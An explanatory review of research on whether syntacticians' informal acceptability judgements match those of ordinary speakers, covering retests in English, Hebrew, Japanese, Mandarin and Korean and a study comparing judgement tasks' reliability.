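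Sprouse and Almeida defended acceptability judgements again in a 2017 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The psychologists Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering had recommended studying grammar through structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered, partly because they thought judgements had serious weaknesses. Sprouse and Almeida replied that the evidence did not support this criticism and that judgements appeared to be reliable, robust and replicable. That description is fair for the contrasts in the large retests.

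An average can also hide differences between kinds of judgement. Linzen and Oseki object that obvious contrasts inflate the agreement rate, and Sprouse and colleagues themselves suggest separating new judgements from old ones. Some judgements are decades old. Juzek and Häussler recount that a 2006 article marked "What did who buy there?" as ungrammatical and credited the observation to publications from 1972 and 1973, and that many linguists had repeated similar judgements in between. If colleagues and readers gradually weed out bad judgements, the failure rate should be above the published 5% for new claims and below it for old ones.

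### When speakers and author disagree

The 5% is the linguists' error rate only if the experiments are never wrong. Suppose that each method simply reports whether a contrast exists. When the methods disagree, one of them is wrong, but when they agree, both could be right or both could be wrong. Let *a* be the share of contrasts that informal judgements get wrong, *b* the share that experiments get wrong, and *c* the share that both get wrong. Then:

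disagreement = (*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *c*) = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

Linguists and experiments would disagree on 5% of contrasts if the linguists were wrong on 5% and the experiments on none, or the reverse. They would also disagree on 5% if the linguists were wrong on 20% and the experiments on 15%, provided that the linguists were also wrong on every contrast in that 15%.

The last case would require the two methods to share most of their mistakes. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each method would be wrong about only 2.6% of contrasts. But some sentences probably mislead both linguists and ordinary speakers. Culbertson and Gross, in *Are Linguists Better Subjects?*, give the example "The horse walked past the barn fell". A speaker may reject it at first, then read "The horse that was walked past the barn fell" and realise that the first sentence can mean the same thing. If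 a linguist and a hundred online participants all stopped at their first reaction, they would agree but be wrong about what they could accept.

To find out who is right about a contrast, Sprouse and colleagues propose listing everything that might have misled either side and then changing one factor at a time. For example, an experimenter could play a recording of "That John likes Mary Jane didn't believe" with a pause after "Mary". If speakers then agreed with the article, the written presentation probably caused the disagreement. This is slow because each contrast needs its own experiments, and some need unusual participants, such as people with different amounts of training in syntax. In 2013 Sprouse and colleagues knew of no such follow-up for any disagreement in the literature.

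Critics have mostly suspected the linguists of bias. Dąbrowska (2010), in *Naive v. expert intuitions*, compares them to observers in other sciences who know what they are supposed to find. In a 1963 study, people who expected flatworms to contract and turn their heads in response to light recorded more of these movements than people who did not. Doctors who know that a patient is getting the real drug are more likely to record an improvement than doctors who don't. Dąbrowska says that a syntactician who consults their own intuitions is like a doctor and patient in one person, who knows which treatment is being given.

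However, such bias can have created few of the contrasts in the sample, because only eight of 149 failed to replicate in the forced-choice task. The Mechanical Turk workers had presumably never heard of the theories at stake, so if an author had imagined a difference to suit a theory, the contrast would usually have failed. But an author can also exaggerate a small difference by starring a sentence that is only slightly worse, or leave out inconvenient examples. A retest that checks the direction of published contrasts would not reveal either problem.

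The linguist Frederick Newmeyer suggested instead that trained linguists are better at setting aside an odd meaning or a rare word and judging only the structure. If he is right, some disagreements are due to errors by untrained readers. This explanation fits the eight failed contrasts at least as well as bias does, since most of the sentences are hard to read and several need a particular intonation. But that argument is based on how the sentences look, and nobody had tested the explanation on them when the results appeared.

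### Linguists and other speakers on the same sentences

Researchers can look for bias or expertise more directly by giving the same sentences to linguists and to other people. The philosopher Michael Devitt had argued that linguists' intuitions deserve more trust because a good theory makes them better observers of language. Culbertson and Gross tested this on 42 people with different amounts of training. Each had 15 minutes to rate 73 sentences, taken from an introductory class and a textbook, on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 4 (terrible). The instructions were to ignore school grammar rules and to call a sentence good if they would or could say it under appropriate circumstances.

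Culbertson and Gross then compared the ratings of every pair of people. The table shows the average squared correlations, which range from 0 (one person's ratings don't predict another's at all) to 1 (they predict them perfectly).

| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with the linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists with a PhD and research experience in syntax | 7 | 0.48 | – |
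| Students with at least one class in syntax | 17 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Students of cognitive science with no syntax | 11 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| College-educated people with no cognitive science | 7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Students who had never studied syntax agreed with the linguists about as well as students who had. Only the last group stood out. It had seven people, and 30% of the pairs among them showed no significant correlation. Culbertson and Gross doubt that a lack of linguistic theory explains this, because the cognitive science students had not studied syntax either. More likely, the seven did not know what such a task is for. Some of them said they had marked a sentence down because they could think of a better way to put it, or because it contained a word they would not use. Clearer instructions or some practice might remove the difference, but Culbertson and Gross did not test either.

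Culbertson and Gross acknowledge that groups can agree and still be wrong, but they think it very unlikely that the three consistent groups were wrong and the inconsistent one was right. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the groups at the two extremes had seven members each and introductory examples leave little room for theoretical bias. Everyone in the study also had some higher education, although Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole had found in fieldwork among the Vai people of Liberia that schooling and literacy had little effect on linguistic judgements, though they did affect how people explained them.

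Devitt replied in 2010 that Culbertson and Gross made too much of the difference between acceptability and grammaticality, and that he could accommodate their results. Gross and Culbertson defended the distinction in *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions*. They argued that an asterisk usually records that a sentence sounds unacceptable, and that linguists use grammaticality to explain why. Training may well improve linguists' explanations without improving their perception of whether a sentence sounds acceptable.

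Dąbrowska studied long-distance questions, in which the question word belongs to a later clause, as "what" belongs with "means" in "What do you think it means?" Linguists have unusual experience of these questions because the ones they invent are much more varied than the very uniform ones people normally use. She compared 423 examples from recordings of British speech with 87 from works on linguistics.

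| Feature of the question | Speech | Linguistics texts |
|---|---|---|
| The main subject is "you" | 90% | 62% |
| The main verb is "think" or "say" | 86% | 67% |
| The later clause begins with a word such as "that" | 5% | 52% |
| The question word has moved across two or more clause boundaries | 0% | 9% |

A linguist may have read many sentences like "Who did Mary hope that Tom would tell Bill that he should visit?", which hardly anyone says. To see whether this exposure affects judgements, Dąbrowska compared linguists' ratings with those lay speakers had given in an earlier study. The sentences included typical questions, questions that differed from the typical form in one or more respects, and ungrammatical sentences for comparison. The earlier study had shown that lay speakers prefer the typical questions, although syntacticians regard the less typical ones as equally grammatical.

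The linguists' ratings differed from those of the lay speakers. Dąbrowska suggests this may be because linguists believe that sentences with the same structure must be equally good, or because they have got used to the unusual ones. She concludes that syntacticians should not test their theories on their own intuitions.

In their 2017 commentary, Sprouse and Almeida pointed out a result of Dąbrowska's that does not fit theoretical bias. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition rated questions that reach into a complex noun phrase, like "What did you hear the claim that Mary bought?", higher than lay speakers did. These linguists' theories forbid such questions, so bias should have lowered their ratings. Familiarity explains the result better. Dąbrowska quotes the linguist William Snyder, who wrote that many linguists admit they can no longer hear what is wrong with certain sentences and have "simply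 memorized" the standard judgements. This weakens the argument that long-established judgements have passed many checks, since someone who repeats a memorised judgement has not checked it.

These differences are compatible with the 95 per cent agreement rate, because linguists may rate both sentences of a pair higher than other people do, or care less about unusual words, and still put the two sentences in the same order. But the comparison shows that a linguist's judgement of a single sentence is a poor indication of how acceptable it sounds to most speakers.

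### The judgements that the retests left out

The 95% agreement rate covers standard acceptability judgements, which Sprouse and colleagues estimate at 48% of the journal's English examples. Juzek and Häussler examined 4,334 judgements in articles from the same ten years that had at least one author who was probably a native speaker of American English, and classified 60% as standard. Sprouse and colleagues put judgements about coreference (whether two expressions can refer to the same person or thing) at 15% and those about other questions of interpretation at 23%, while Juzek and Häussler put them at 27% and 9%. Together, these two types, which concern what sentences can mean, make up more than a third of the evidence in both counts (38% and 37%).

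The conflicting early results on "All the boys didn't leave" are one reason to expect less agreement on meaning. A speaker who denies that a sentence has a particular meaning may just not have thought of it, so an experimenter has to bring out each possible meaning with training or a suitable story. Different stories may produce different answers.

A dispute about coreference shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Most linguists hold that "her" can refer to Sally in "Her brother visited Sally at college". In 1997 Peter Gordon and Randall Hendrick reported that non-linguists did not accept this, and they rejected the theory based on linguists' judgements in favour of one that fitted their participants' judgements. Culbertson and Gross object that Gordon and Hendrick tested only a few constructions and quoted a handful of linguists, who did not fully agree. For example, Paul Postal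 questioned whether "his" could refer to John in "His father hates John", while James Higginbotham accepted that reading. Much of the gap between linguists and participants also disappeared when Gordon and Hendrick controlled for the other sentences in the questionnaire. In 2007 Nina Kazanina and colleagues, using partly similar methods, found good evidence for the relevant part of the standard theory in a variety of sentence structures.

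The remaining types raise practical problems. If a judgement depends on intonation, speakers have to hear a recording or see the stress marked. If only a few words fit a construction, eight versions of it will repeat the same words, and speakers may start to respond to the repetition.

The later studies of *Linguistic Inquiry* did not fill this gap. Mahowald and colleagues left out contrasts that depended mainly on interpretation, and Juzek and Häussler tested only standard judgements. Experiments have tested particular questions of meaning, but nobody appears to have retested a random sample of the journal's judgements about interpretation, so their convergence rate is unknown. The existing retests do not rule out a rate of 80%, for example, which would make the rate for all the journal's English examples about 87%.

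### Sentences without partners

The 95% rate is also for pairs of sentences, so it is little help in judging whether speakers find a starred sentence bad. When Juzek and Häussler had speakers rate 100 sentences individually, 20 had average ratings on the wrong side of the midpoint. The instructions asked how natural each sentence sounded "with respect to the grammaticality" and told speakers not to worry about meaning, so a sentence like "The storm intentionally broke the window" should get a high rating.

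Juzek and Häussler argue that linguists often use judgements in ways that a test of sentence pairs does not cover. For example, an article by Thomas Stroik relies on the acceptability of "Chris helped Pat, but Sam didn't help her", which has no relevant bad counterpart. Their collection has 383 more unmarked sentences than marked ones, so at least 383 unmarked sentences have no marked partner of their own.

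Other arguments require comparing more than two sentences. A linguist may want to know whether two problems in a sentence make each other worse. Suppose a sentence with neither problem scores 6 out of 7, one with only the first scores 5, and one with only the second scores 4.5. If the effects add up, a sentence with both problems should score 3.5. A score of 2.5 would show that the two problems together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. To test this, the linguist needs four sentence types and the sizes of the differences between them, so knowing which sentence in each pair is better isn't enough.

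Sprouse and colleagues reply that syntacticians mostly argue from contrasts. They quote Željko Bošković and Howard Lasnik, who say their judgements "are intended as relative rather than absolute". Comparing a matched pair also removes much of what makes single ratings hard to interpret. One unmarked sentence in Juzek and Häussler's experiment, "John is much taller than Mary than Bill is", averaged only 2.5. Readers probably expect the sentence to end after "Mary" and are confused when it continues, so the low score is weak evidence about the grammar. Comparing it with a sentence that is equally difficult but has a different structure would be a much better test.

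The reply works less well for starred sentences that speakers like. These are some of the cases that Juzek and Häussler found:

| Starred sentence | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| I read something yesterday John had recommended. | 6.08 |
| John pounded the yam yesterday to a very fine and juicy pulp. | 6.02 |
| October 1st, he came back. | 5.74 |
| John said to take care of himself. | 5.02 |
| There are a cat and a dog in the yard. | 4.54 |

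The first comes from an article by Danny Fox, who considered it ungrammatical without "that" before "John". Speakers might well prefer the version with "that", and the contrast would then count as a successful replication. But Fox claimed that the grammar excludes the version without it, and an average of 6.08 makes this hard to believe without an explanation of why an ungrammatical sentence sounds so good. Idan Landau's claim about "October 1st, he came back" has the same problem. Landau argued that a date like this cannot come at the front of a sentence, although an expression like "that day" can. A preference for "He came back October 1st" would not establish that.

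Sprouse and colleagues also object that experimenters can correct for how each participant uses a rating scale, but not for how each journal author uses stars. One author may star anything slightly odd, while another stars only hopeless cases. Some sentences will then fall on the wrong side of a cut-off even if the author and the speakers hear them the same way. Juzek and Häussler tried to reduce this problem by including only authors who also had intermediate marks available. They add that if stars still meant such different things to different authors, linguists could not safely combine judgements from several articles in one theory. That seems right, so the objection defends authors' perceptions but implies that their stars are an unreliable record of them.

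Sprouse and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best separated starred from unmarked sentences, and 30 sentence types fell on the wrong side of it in at least one of the two rating tasks. Thirteen of the 30 belonged to contrasts that had replicated in all three tasks, under both the ordinary two-tailed test and the mixed model. In these contrasts, the author was right about which sentence was better, although at least one of the two was out of place on the scale as a whole.

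Juzek and Häussler would reserve experiments for examples that are in doubt or essential to a theory. They think informal judgements are good enough for clear cases and for exploring new ideas.

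## Retests of doubtful examples and of languages other than English

The English retests covered a whole book or a random sample, so obvious and doubtful contrasts counted equally towards the result. In *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, Linzen and Oseki instead tested published contrasts that sounded wrong to them in their respective native languages, Hebrew and Japanese. They did this because many published contrasts are too obvious to need testing, and because English, which supplies about half of the acceptability judgements in *Linguistic Inquiry*, has far more linguists to check it than most languages do.

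### Obvious and subtle contrasts

Their argument starts from three classes of judgement that Alec Marantz distinguished in *Generative linguistics within the cognitive neuroscience of language* (2005). The first is word salad, such as "Man the book a woman those to given has", which is roughly English with Japanese word order. The second covers facts that no speaker disputes, for example that "The men are leaving" and "The bear snuffled" are good, while "The men is leaving" and "The bear snuffleds" are not. The third consists of subtle contrasts, such as where a question word can move from or which noun a pronoun can refer to. Critics of informal judgements rarely dispute those outside the third class.

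Journal articles, like textbooks, contain obvious contrasts. The random sample from *Linguistic Inquiry* included "I hate eating sushi" versus "I seem eating sushi", and "Wallace and Greg like each other" versus "Each other like Wallace and Greg". Barring fraud, such contrasts will replicate, and each one raises the convergence rate. In the main forced-choice analysis by Sprouse and colleagues, eight of 149 contrasts failed to replicate. If half of the 149 were obvious and could not have failed, the failure rate among the rest was 8 in 75 (11%); if four fifths were obvious, it was 8 in 30 (27%). Linzen and Oseki give examples of obvious contrasts in the sample but don't count them, so the actual failure rate among the less obvious ones is unknown.

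Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A random sample is the right way to test Wasow and Arnold's claim that the journals were full of highly questionable data, because that claim is about the journals as a whole. But a linguist who wants to build on one subtle contrast needs the failure rate for subtle contrasts, which the random samples do not provide. Separating subtle contrasts from obvious ones is also harder than the examples suggest, because deciding which contrasts are obvious is itself an informal judgement. Linzen and Oseki point out that nobody has shown a link between how obvious a judgement is and how much theory depends on it, so one cannot assume that the subtle contrasts are the ones that matter to theory.

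### Doubtful contrasts in Hebrew and Japanese

For each language, Linzen and Oseki chose 14 subtle contrasts that they doubted and four obvious ones as controls. Most came from journal articles, dissertations and books of the 1980s and 1990s. They recruited volunteers through Facebook because paid platforms have few Hebrew or Japanese speakers. Seventy-six people completed the Hebrew survey and 98 the Japanese one. Each person rated both sentences in each contrast, with other sentences in between, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The surveys had to be short, so each contrast appeared in only one wording.

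All eight controls replicated by a wide margin, with differences of more than three points. The doubtful contrasts did much worse.

| Result for the 14 doubtful contrasts | Hebrew | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the published direction | 7 | 10 |
| Not significant, leaning in the published direction | 4 | 1 |
| Not significant, leaning the other way | 1 | 3 |
| Significant reversal | 2 | 0 |

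Altogether 11 of 28 failed, or 39%, which is rather less than the "approximately half" in the article's abstract.

One of the two reversals involved the Hebrew for "These are the books that Dan filed without reading". Ur Shlonsky had marked the version without "them" after "reading" as unacceptable, but speakers rated it 4.97 and the version with "them" 4.29. In the other reversal, which involved a sentence about dogs that bit their owners, speakers preferred an ordinary relative clause to the participle that the article favoured. One Japanese judgement that failed to replicate concerned a verb form that expresses respect. According to the article, the form is acceptable in "Hanako introduced Mary to Professor Tanaka" but not in "Hanako introduced Professor Tanaka to Mary". Speakers rated the second sentence slightly higher, at 4.45 against 4.18.

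The missing contrasts may be real but small. Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 points. The five null results in the published direction had differences of 0.11 to 0.36, so a larger study might confirm some of these contrasts. Linzen and Oseki respond that anyone who defends a contrast on these grounds must also believe that a single linguist can detect by introspection a difference too small to show up reliably among 76 or 98 speakers. A colleague who disagreed would then need thousands of participants to challenge one person's intuition.

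Another defence is that the author was describing a different variety of the language. If the speakers had belonged to two dialects with opposite preferences, the differences between each speaker's ratings of the two sentences should have formed two clusters. They formed one, usually with its peak at zero, because many people gave both sentences the same score. This does not exclude a small group who shared the author's judgement, and Linzen and Oseki concede that they cannot conclusively refute linguists who say a judgement describes only the author's own grammar. Age may also explain the disagreement, since the volunteers were probably at least a generation younger than most of the authors.

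### Starred sentences that score 6 out of 7

Some of the contrasts that replicated still do not support the published judgements. Shlonsky's *Clause Structure and Word Order in Hebrew and Arabic* (1997) gives "The books disappeared from the library" as good and stars the verb-first version, literally "Disappeared the books from the library". Speakers also preferred the normal order, rating it 6.81 against 6.06 for the verb-first order, a highly significant difference. But 6.06 is a very good score, higher than those of nine of the 14 unstarred sentences in the doubtful Hebrew contrasts. In Japanese, a sentence meaning "Who bought what why?" averaged only 2.89, although it was the unstarred member of a contrast that replicated.

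The star on the verb-first sentence was a claim that Hebrew grammar does not generate it. The ratings show only that speakers like it a little less than the alternative, which is a much weaker finding. Many languages have two ways to say the same thing, and speakers can consistently prefer one even when both are grammatical. Frequency or context could also explain a gap of three quarters of a point between two sentences that both sound fine. Linzen and Oseki argue that high scores for both sentences in a pair cast doubt on the idea that the lower-rated one is ungrammatical, even when the contrast is real.

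Several other contrasts have the same problem. Of the 28 doubtful contrasts, 17 passed the usual test of a significant difference, but only nine of these, four in Hebrew and five in Japanese, also had the unstarred sentence rated above the midpoint of 4 and the starred one below it. For the other eight, the experiment supports the author's ordering but not an obvious division into good and bad. However, a fixed midpoint is a crude criterion, and Japanese speakers gave low scores to many sentences of both kinds.

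### A doubtful sample and a random one

The 39% failure rate for Hebrew and Japanese is not comparable with the 5% for English contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*, because Linzen and Oseki selected contrasts they doubted. They estimate that for each one they doubted, there were dozens they did not. If there were 24, and all of those replicated, the overall failure rate would be 0.39 / 25, or about 1.6%, which is lower than the English rate. The other contrasts will not all replicate, but nobody has tested them. Linzen and Oseki say that their results do not show a replicability crisis in either language.

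They made two indirect comparisons with English, at Diogo Almeida's suggestion. The first used the 13 English contrasts that carried a question mark in the original article, perhaps because the author expected objections. Only one failed, against 11 of 28 in Hebrew and Japanese. The second used the 20 English contrasts with the smallest effects. On the 7-point scale, five of these went in the wrong direction and six more were not significant, so English did no better by this measure. But a small measured effect is nearly the same thing as a failure to replicate, so choosing contrasts by effect size almost guarantees a high failure rate. The question marks are a fairer basis for comparison, though 13 contrasts are few, and the marks show authors' caution rather than readers' doubts.

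Linzen and Oseki also conclude that linguists can identify questionable contrasts with considerable accuracy, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Their doubts were wrong, or at least unconfirmed, for 17 of 28 contrasts. More importantly, the controls were all obvious, and the experiment included no subtle contrasts that the two linguists trusted. So we can't tell whether their doubts predicted failure or whether subtle contrasts in these languages fail about 39% of the time whatever a linguist thinks of them. Adding 14 trusted but subtle contrasts in each language would have distinguished these two explanations.

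### Mandarin Chinese

Mandarin has had both a textbook retest and a broad journal retest, so it allows a closer comparison with English. Chen, Xu and Xie (2020), in *Assessing introspective linguistic judgments quantitatively*, tested 557 examples from *The Syntax of Chinese*, a widely used 2009 textbook. Ratings from 148 native speakers confirmed 141 of 158 pairs, or 89.2%. Chen and colleagues then retested the 17 failed pairs in a forced-choice task, and 12 passed. The final rate was 96.8%, close to the 98% for Adger's English textbook, and the remaining five pairs needed further study. As in the two-step English experiment, the second step could only raise the rate because it retested only the failed pairs.

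Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual influences and sources of variability in acceptability judgments*, took up to six sentences marked with a star or two question marks from each of 68 research articles. The articles came from ten journals, some published in English and some in Chinese. They removed sentences that depended on intonation, focus, coreference or a particular reading, which left 337. For 90 of these, they had to write the more acceptable counterpart themselves. Speakers from Beijing and Guangzhou rated the sentences from 1 to 7. After exclusions, the sample included 187 speakers from Beijing, whose first language was Mandarin, and 191 from Guangzhou, who had grown up with both Cantonese and Mandarin.

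The Beijing speakers confirmed 289 of the 337 contrasts (85.8%) and the Guangzhou speakers 291 (86.4%), compared with 93% for the same kind of task and test in English. But each speaker saw only a sixth of the sentences and never both members of a pair, so each comparison used about 31 ratings from one group of people and 31 from another. By a standard calculation, such a design has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. In the English sample of Mahowald and colleagues, 19 of 100 contrasts were smaller than 0.5 standard deviations, so a design like this would have missed a good number of English contrasts too. Significant reversals were as rare as in English, with four in each region (1.2%) and two of 149 in the English ratings (1.3%).

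Hu and colleagues retested the 60 pairs that had failed in at least one region, using a forced-choice task with new speakers. Thirty-three passed in both regions, bringing the total that passed to 310 of 337, or 92%. They then examined the other 27 individually. Three should not have been in the sample, one of them because of a typing error. They attributed eight other failures to an ambiguity, an odd word or a missing context. For example, an author had marked "You carefully return" as ungrammatical to show that the verb *huí* cannot stand alone, but *huí* can also mean "reply", and the sentence may be fine with that meaning.

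They considered the other 16 a real problem for the original claims. One article argued that *cónglái* ("ever") is good in a sentence meaning "Ancient China has always prevented population movement" and bad when the sentence also contains "not". Almost all speakers preferred the sentence with "not". Another article marked "I was praised" as bad with the passive word *bèi*, which traditionally goes with unpleasant events such as criticism. Speakers rated the sentence 6.9 out of 7, slightly higher than "I was criticised". Hu and colleagues suggest that *bèi* has lost its negative meaning. If so, the author may have relied on a rule that once held, rather than heard a contrast that never existed.

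The bilingual speakers gave much the same answers as the Beijing speakers. In the forced-choice experiments, the Beijing speakers' preferences were somewhat stronger, but the two groups differed on whether a contrast replicated for just ten pairs, or 3% of the sample. Whether an article's first author came from mainland China also made no detectable difference to the ratings. These results weaken the idea that only a monolingual speaker of the standard variety can give trustworthy judgements. They may not extend to remote areas where people learn Mandarin as a true second language, since Guangzhou is a large city where Mandarin is common.

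### Korean

The Korean retests began before the work on Hebrew and Japanese. *FAQ: Do Non-linguists Share the Same Intuition as Linguists?* (Song, Choe and Oh, 2014) tested about a thousand sentences from two volumes of a linguistics journal on 138 speakers and found a convergence rate of 84.75%. A larger study, *Measuring the Degree of Convergence between Informal and Formal Acceptability Judgments* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2017), tested 287 pairs drawn at random from 1,554 in the 1991–2014 issues of *Studies in Generative Grammar*, a Korean journal of theoretical syntax. The 328 speakers gave 68,388 ratings on a 5-point scale, and a one-tailed test confirmed 88.15% of the pairs.

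Song and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, a kappa test that accounts for the size of the difference as well as its direction, which lowered the rate to 82.93%. They sorted the results by whether speakers disagreed with the linguist about the good sentence, the bad one, both or neither.

| Source of the examples | Contrasts | Confirmed by ratings | After forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
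| Hebrew, hand-picked as doubtful | 14 | 50% | – |
| Japanese, hand-picked as doubtful | 14 | 71% | – |
| Mandarin textbook | 158 | 89% | 97% |
| Mandarin articles, ten journals | 337 | 86% | 92% |
| Korean articles, one journal, 1991–2014 | 287 | 88% | – |

The gap between the Korean and English convergence rates depends on which English figure is used. The usual 95% comes from forced choice, while the Korean speakers gave ratings. If both journals really had the same convergence rate, a gap as large as that between 88% for Korean and 95% for English would appear in only about 3% of comparisons between samples of these sizes. The English rate for ratings with a one-tailed test was 93%, and a gap as large as that between 88% and 93% would appear in roughly 10% to 15% of comparisons. The Korean rate is probably lower, but the evidence is not strong when ratings are compared with ratings.

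Experimental design may also account for part of the difference. Song, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Different Ways to Test Acceptability Judgments*, gave speakers the same Korean sentences in two experiments with different controls. They concluded that sentences must appear in random order and that speakers' social background can affect the results. Cho (2023), in a review titled *Experimental syntax and its application to Korean*, described a lack of convergence between formal and informal methods in Korean, in contrast to English. That seems too strong, since more than four fifths of contrasts were confirmed even under the strict criterion. Cho also reports similar disagreement between experts and non-experts, and calls for studies that identify the differences and their causes.

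### Do small communities check less?

Linzen and Oseki attribute the lower replication rates outside English to weaker checking by other linguists. Colin Phillips had defended informal judgements on the grounds that an example must survive conference audiences, referees and later readers before other linguists rely on it. These checks need people who speak the language, but a talk on Hebrew at a general conference may have no native speaker in the audience, and a general journal may not find a referee who knows both the language and the theory. Later researchers who do not speak Hebrew have to trust the published judgement.

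One of their contrasts shows how the last check can fail. A 2004 article relied partly on the claim that Hebrew speakers say the equivalent of "cow Swiss brown" but not "cow brown Swiss". Tal Siloni had challenged the contrast in a 2001 footnote. The analysis remained influential, and a 2006 article on Welsh cited the Hebrew contrast without mentioning the disagreement. In the experiment, speakers rated the two orders 6.35 and 6.06, not a significant difference.

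The statistical evidence is thin. Four of the 14 doubtful Japanese contrasts came from journals devoted to East Asian or Japanese linguistics, where referees are more likely to be native speakers, and all four replicated. The other ten came from books or general journals, and four of them failed to replicate. If the four failures had been distributed at random among the 14 contrasts, there would still have been a 21% chance that none came from the specialised journals. Linzen and Oseki reasonably call this evidence anecdotal.

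A lack of referees who know the language is less likely to explain the results for Korean. *Studies in Generative Grammar* is published in Korea by a society of generative linguists, so its editors should have had little trouble finding referees who speak Korean. Yet *A Comparison of Korean Acceptability Data in the Journals* found significantly lower convergence rates in that journal and in *Kwukehak*, another Korean journal, than in *Linguistic Inquiry*. Of the two Korean journals, *Kwukehak* had the higher rate. The paper suggests insufficient peer review as one possible cause. If that is right, perhaps a smaller field has fewer rivals with a reason to attack an example, or referees there concentrate on the theory and do not check the data.

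The retests differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. The English journal retests used eight or twelve versions of each contrast, while the Hebrew, Japanese and Mandarin journal retests used one, so a single ambiguous verb could make a contrast fail to replicate. The Korean sample goes back to 1991 and the English one only to 2001. A proper test of the peer-review explanation would use the same task and number of versions to compare equally subtle contrasts, some checked by many native-speaking linguists before publication and others by few. None of the retests did this. No one appears to have run a large retest on a language such as Maltese or Chichewa, where Linzen and Oseki would expect failures to be at least as common.

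Their remedy, which does not depend on the explanation being right, is an online database of published judgements where native speakers could vote on a contrast, describe a context that changes it or post a counterexample from real use. The database would also link articles that discuss the same example, so that a reader of the article on Welsh could have found Siloni's footnote. Linguists would then run formal experiments only on subtle contrasts they disagreed about. This would save effort in languages where participants are hard to find, but it would miss any contrast that all the linguists had misjudged in the same way.

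## Giving the same judgement test twice

The retests so far compared ordinary speakers with linguists. They do not show how consistently the speakers would answer if they took the same test again, or how much the results would change with other speakers. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) investigated both questions for six ways of turning judgements into scores.

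### One test, three rounds

Sprouse and colleagues had written eight sentence pairs for each contrast in their random sample from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Langsford and colleagues picked one of these pairs at random for each of 150 contrasts, which gave them 300 sentences. They wanted to know whether a given sentence would get the same score twice, so a wide variety of sentences was more useful than many versions of a few. With only one pair per contrast, however, they could say little about any particular contrast.

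In the first round, each participant answered 40 questions in a rating task and 40 in a choice task. To interfere with their memory of their answers, participants then did six visual puzzles, each of which asked them to find the one difference between two alternating versions of a picture. They then answered the same 80 questions again in a new order. For the third round, the researchers recruited new people, who answered once and saw a new random selection of sentences.

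All the participants came from Mechanical Turk. Exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, left 270 people who had taken the test twice and 264 who had taken it once. About half of each group did the Likert scale and the random pairs in the table below, and the rest did magnitude estimation and the matched pairs.

| Task | What the speaker did | How the answers became scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Clicked one of five buttons between "Bad" and "Good" | Average z-score |
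| Magnitude estimation | Gave any positive number, relative to a reference sentence worth 100 | Average logarithm, with or without conversion to z-scores |
| Matched pairs | Chose between the two members of a contrast | Share of choices |
| Random pairs | Chose between two sentences drawn at random from the 300 | Share of choices, or a Thurstone model |

The logarithms keep a few very large numbers from dominating an average. Speakers could also answer that the two sentences were equally acceptable, so the choices were not strictly forced. Each person saw only a fraction of the material, so in each round a sentence received about 18 ratings per rating task, and a matched pair received about 36 choices.

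### From choices to a scale

When sentences are paired at random, the share of times people choose a sentence is a crude score, because they will often choose a mediocre sentence if it happens to be paired with bad ones. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way around this problem, which Langsford and colleagues adapted to sentences.

In their model, every sentence has a position on a hidden scale of acceptability, and a speaker's impression of the sentence fluctuates around that position from one moment to the next. A speaker who sees two sentences compares the two momentary impressions. If the difference is larger than some threshold, the speaker picks the better sentence, and otherwise calls them equally acceptable. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of sentences A and B, *c* the threshold, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. Then:

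probability of choosing A = Φ((*a* − *b* − *c*) / *s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal, bell-shaped distribution that lies below *x*. Suppose A is 10 units above B, the threshold is 5 and *s* is 20. The speaker chooses A with probability Φ(0.25), or 60%. By the same reasoning, the speaker chooses B 23% of the time and calls the sentences equal the remaining 17%.

In practice, the researchers start from the choices, and a computer works out which positions would make those choices likely. If we ignore the threshold, and speakers choose A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, each gap is one unit of *s*. A is then two units above C, so speakers should choose A over C 98% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A small share of the possible pairs is therefore enough. The 300 sentences can form 44,850 pairs, and the first round had only 5,400 comparisons.

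The method assumes that all speakers share the same positions and that acceptability is transitive, so if A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is also better than C. Langsford and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found exceptions to transitivity in sentence judgements. The method's advantage is that speakers never have to use a scale an experimenter designed.

Langsford's doctoral thesis, *Using comparison judgments to study representations* (2017), includes the same experiment and tests the model in two ways. The first test used artificial data based on known positions, some evenly spread and some clustered. The model recovered these patterns well, apart from small errors at the extremes of one of them. In the second test, Langsford used the first-round positions to predict 5,000 choices by the new speakers, 89% of them between sentences that nobody had compared before.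 The answer with the highest predicted probability was correct 67% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among three answers. The probabilities were also about right, so answers with a predicted probability of 70%, for example, occurred roughly 70% of the time. This matters more than the number of correct predictions because it means that the distances between sentences on the scale are informative, as well as their order.

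### Scores for the same sentences

All six measures gave high correlations between rounds, whether the second round used the same speakers or new ones. Matched pairs were the most reliable, although their scores measure only the strength of preference within each pair. Among the measures that place all 300 sentences on one scale, the Likert scale was the most reliable, followed closely by the Thurstone model. Magnitude estimation and the raw shares from random pairs were the least reliable. For every measure, the correlation was lower with new speakers than with the same ones.

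Scores from different tasks correlated at between 0.74 and 0.95. Likert and Thurstone scores agreed most closely, about as well as scores from two groups of speakers doing the same one of these tasks. This is good evidence that limiting speakers to five response options distorts the Likert scores little. If the options had made speakers lump different sentences together or invent distinctions, the Likert scores should have differed more from the Thurstone scores, which are based on choices alone.

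The Likert scores also correlated at 0.94 with the ratings that Sprouse and colleagues published in 2013, even though those ratings came from different people using a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one. One set of averages accounts for about 88% of the variance in the other.

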